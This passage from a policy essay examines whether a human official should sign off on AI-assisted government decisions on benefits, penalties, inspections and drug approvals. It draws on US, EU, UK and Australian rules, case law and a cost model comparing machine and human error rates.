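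This is a demanding account of what a signature should mean, but it lets an agency stop following the seven practices once it decides its officials review independently, even if nobody has measured how independent the review is. Kupor does expect agencies to check a sample of the AI's work when it screens applications. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objects more broadly that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still escape the safeguards. For example, FedScoop reported that Homeland Security decided a Palantir tool used in immigration enforcement isn't high-impact because it only produces address data, but an address can determine whose door officers knock on.

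Homeland Security also has a stricter rule, which bars its staff from relying solely on AI output for arrests, civil penalties or denials of benefits, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. But a revision that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the policy, including this one, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Critics quoted in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* object that the waiver needs no independent review, has no expiry date and doesn't have to be disclosed to Congress or the public.

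### Where the rules differ

| | What a person must do | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take part in the decision, unless an exception applies | None stated |
| AI Act, Articles 14, 15 and 26 | Be able to override or stop the system | An "appropriate" level, which the developer declares |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | In most cases, intervene if the affected person asks | None stated |
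| M-25-21 | Oversee the system, and review a decision on appeal when appropriate | Testing, with no threshold |

Suppose a model misreads a payslip and stops a family's benefit before anyone has looked at the case. In an EU country with no law authorising such automation, the agency has probably broken Article 22 of the GDPR, even if it later corrects the mistake. In Britain the automated decision may be lawful, but the agency has to tell the family about it and have a person review it if they ask. Under OMB memorandum M-25-21, a US federal agency would have to offer timely human review and an appeal where appropriate, and could use an existing appeals process.

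None of these rules sets a maximum error rate. Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the developer has to state that level in the instructions for use. OMB requires agencies to have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that isn't performing "at an appropriate level". So an agency has to decide for itself whether one error in 20 is acceptable, and a court or watchdog may disagree.

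### After the American deadline

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The fields contain the department's own account of its safeguards, so completing them doesn't prove that the safeguards work.

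Other agencies had less to report because they had reclassified some of their tools. The Department of Energy decided that two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory were no longer high-impact, and the EPA did the same with a records management system. Both decisions may be right, since office software is rarely used to make decisions, but they also removed the duty to follow the minimum practices for those tools. The EPA's one remaining deployed high-impact use, apparently the model that ranks hazardous-waste producers for inspection, still didn't meet all the requirements.

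The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services (HHS) posted no update and didn't answer FedScoop's questions. HHS is the FDA's parent department, and its inspector general has since announced an audit of whether HHS governs AI as federal rules require (HHS OIG, *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, published its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the missing information but had deleted other information. The border agency downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier list of safeguards. The immigration enforcement agency moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot",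 which can exempt it from the minimum practices, although it had been in operation since September 2025. For a new airport screening tool, the department marked the appeal process "not applicable". Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned that the tool could lead to someone being kept from travelling or even detained.

When an agency reclassifies a tool as low-risk, it publishes less about the tool, so outsiders have little information about the reclassification, which is the judgement they most need to check. Requiring agencies to publish a reason for every downgrade would help.

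### Reasons, responsibility and a hearing

Even if a model made fewer mistakes than any official, it could still make sense to want a person to sign, partly because people are owed reasons. A US agency that denies an application generally has to give a brief statement of its grounds. Since *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), courts have judged an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time, not on better ones its lawyers think of later. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires EU bodies, including the Commission when it rules on a medicine, to give reasons.

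The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations to look after their own interests, because they have to know how to meet the rules and how to show that a decision-maker has made a mistake. A claimant who is told "Your savings are above £16,000" knows what the limit is and can produce a bank statement if the figure is wrong, but "Your risk score was 0.83" helps with neither. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar idea in a case where a phone company had refused a contract to an Austrian woman after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had led to the result, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough.

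A signature doesn't guarantee a true explanation. An official can approve a score and then write a plausible but unrelated reason, and an LLM can write such a reason in seconds. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* also allows agencies to destroy some intermediate AI records once they have created the record that follows. Someone who appeals might then be unable to find out what model output the official saw.

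Another argument for sign-off is that somebody should answer for the decision. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine learns its own rules. Neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do, so it can seem unfair to blame either of them. Naming an official makes someone formally responsible, but this is fair only if that official had a real chance to prevent the mistake.

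The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). Firms that traded livestock at the Kansas City stockyards complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their fees without considering the evidence. The court held that "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence, but the person who made the decision had to consider it. When the dispute returned in 1941, however, the court objected to lawyers questioning the secretary about how he had reached his decision. Outsiders could therefore rarely check whether an official had fulfilled the duty. An official who signs after reading an AI summary is in much the same position, except that software can now record which documents the official opened and for how long.

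Requiring a human decision can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that seemed to waive the interest on his tax debt. The Federal Court held, by a majority, that the letter wasn't a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of making one, so the tax office could still demand the interest.

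Finally, people want a chance to be heard. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before an agency could stop someone's welfare payments, because a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on during an appeal. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it let the government stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing, because recipients could already respond in writing and were less likely than people on welfare to be destitute. The court weighed the interest at stake, the risk of error, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. It had little firm evidence about errors, as the parties' figures for how often such decisions were reversed ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases they counted.

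A hearing may matter to people even when it doesn't change the decision. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) gave students a task with a target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to affect the target rated it fairer than those who had no say. The students had far less at stake than a benefit claimant. The result is also troubling, because an agency could make people feel better by inviting comments that nobody reads.

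### What if the person is less accurate?

The strongest objection to this is that a less accurate decision-maker harms the people it is meant to protect. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 5% of eligible families and a machine would wrongly refuse 2%. Keeping the officials means 300 more of every 10,000 eligible families go without money they are owed. Few of those families would accept that a human signature justified their loss. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people would do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

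The size of the sacrifice can be worked out with the earlier condition for dropping review, in which S is the saving per case, C is the harm from an error, and m and h are the error rates of the machine and the human process. Let V be what a human decision is worth per case for reasons other than accuracy. The agency should then drop the person only if

m − h ≤ (S − V) ÷ C

If S is $50, C is $100,000 and the machine's error rate is three percentage points lower, keeping the officials makes sense only if V is more than $3,050 per case. If C is only $5,000, V has to be more than $200. So a less accurate official is hardest to justify where mistakes do the most harm, which is also where the law tends to require human involvement. Supporters of sign-off can reply that V also rises with the stakes, since people care more about being heard when they might lose their home than a small payment, but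 V would have to rise about as fast as the harm.

A better reply, for penalties, is that it seems wrong to punish someone on statistical evidence alone. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. There is a 50.1% chance that any given spectator got in without paying, yet it seems wrong for a court to make that person pay on this basis. A higher probability doesn't obviously remove the problem. If 95% of the people a fraud model flags are guilty, penalising all of them may be more accurate than many human decisions, but one in 20 of those penalised is innocent and is punished for resembling other people. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) add that relying on such evidence gives people less reason to obey the law, because a spectator's chance of being held liable is the same whether or not they bought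 a ticket.

This argument supports requiring evidence about the individual, such as an employer's statement that the claimant was working that week. It doesn't support requiring sign-off alone, because an official who approves a penalty based on a high score is relying on the same statistics that produced the score.

The comparison of error rates is also open to doubt. A test on closed files leaves out what a claimant could tell an official, so officials who hold hearings may be more accurate in practice than in the test. This objection does not apply to officials who only read the file and sign.

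Huq's objection is much stronger against a rule that a person must make every decision than against letting the machine decide while the agency gives reasons, names a responsible official and hears anyone who disagrees. The second arrangement keeps most of the machine's accuracy, so the remaining dispute is over how much of the human involvement must come before the decision takes effect.

### Review of every case, or an appeal?

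The agency has to give reasons for every refusal, but a person doesn't have to write them all. If a claim fails because the claimant's savings exceed the limit, ordinary software can give the actual reason and the figure it used. If it fails because the claimant's account isn't credible, an official has to make that judgement and explain it, since a model's score doesn't include a reason the claimant could respond to. Claims the agency grants in full need hardly any explanation.

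Responsibility is better assigned at the level of the system. A caseworker who notices the same fault in 50 files can correct those 50, but only the official in charge of the system can fix the cause or switch the system off. The signature that M-25-21 requires on an impact assessment is therefore a sensible way to assign responsibility, provided that the official who signs has real power over the system and stays accountable for its later performance. Adding a caseworker's signature to every decision helps mainly if the caseworker has the time and information to disagree.

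Whether an appeal is enough depends on what happens to people while they wait. Someone who would lose their only income needs a hearing before payments stop, as in *Goldberg*, or needs the agency to keep paying until the appeal is over. A company disputing a modest fine can usually wait. Appeals also correct only the errors people challenge, as Michigan's false fraud findings showed, so an agency that wants to find the rest has to look for them itself.

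The law seldom gives a firm the right to be heard before a regulatory inspection, since a warning would let it hide the evidence. The law's aims therefore don't require a person to review each decision to inspect a firm, though someone should answer for the model that makes those decisions. But a finding that a firm broke the rules requires evidence about that firm, and the firm needs a chance to answer that evidence before the penalty takes effect.

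A drug company can argue its case throughout the regulator's review and challenge a refusal. The patients who will take the drug have no such opportunity, and most don't yet know they will take it. They depend on the regulator publishing its reasons, so that doctors and researchers can criticise them, and on officials who can explain under questioning why they accepted the evidence. A regulator reviews only a few dozen new drugs a year, so it can have someone study each application closely enough to give that explanation.
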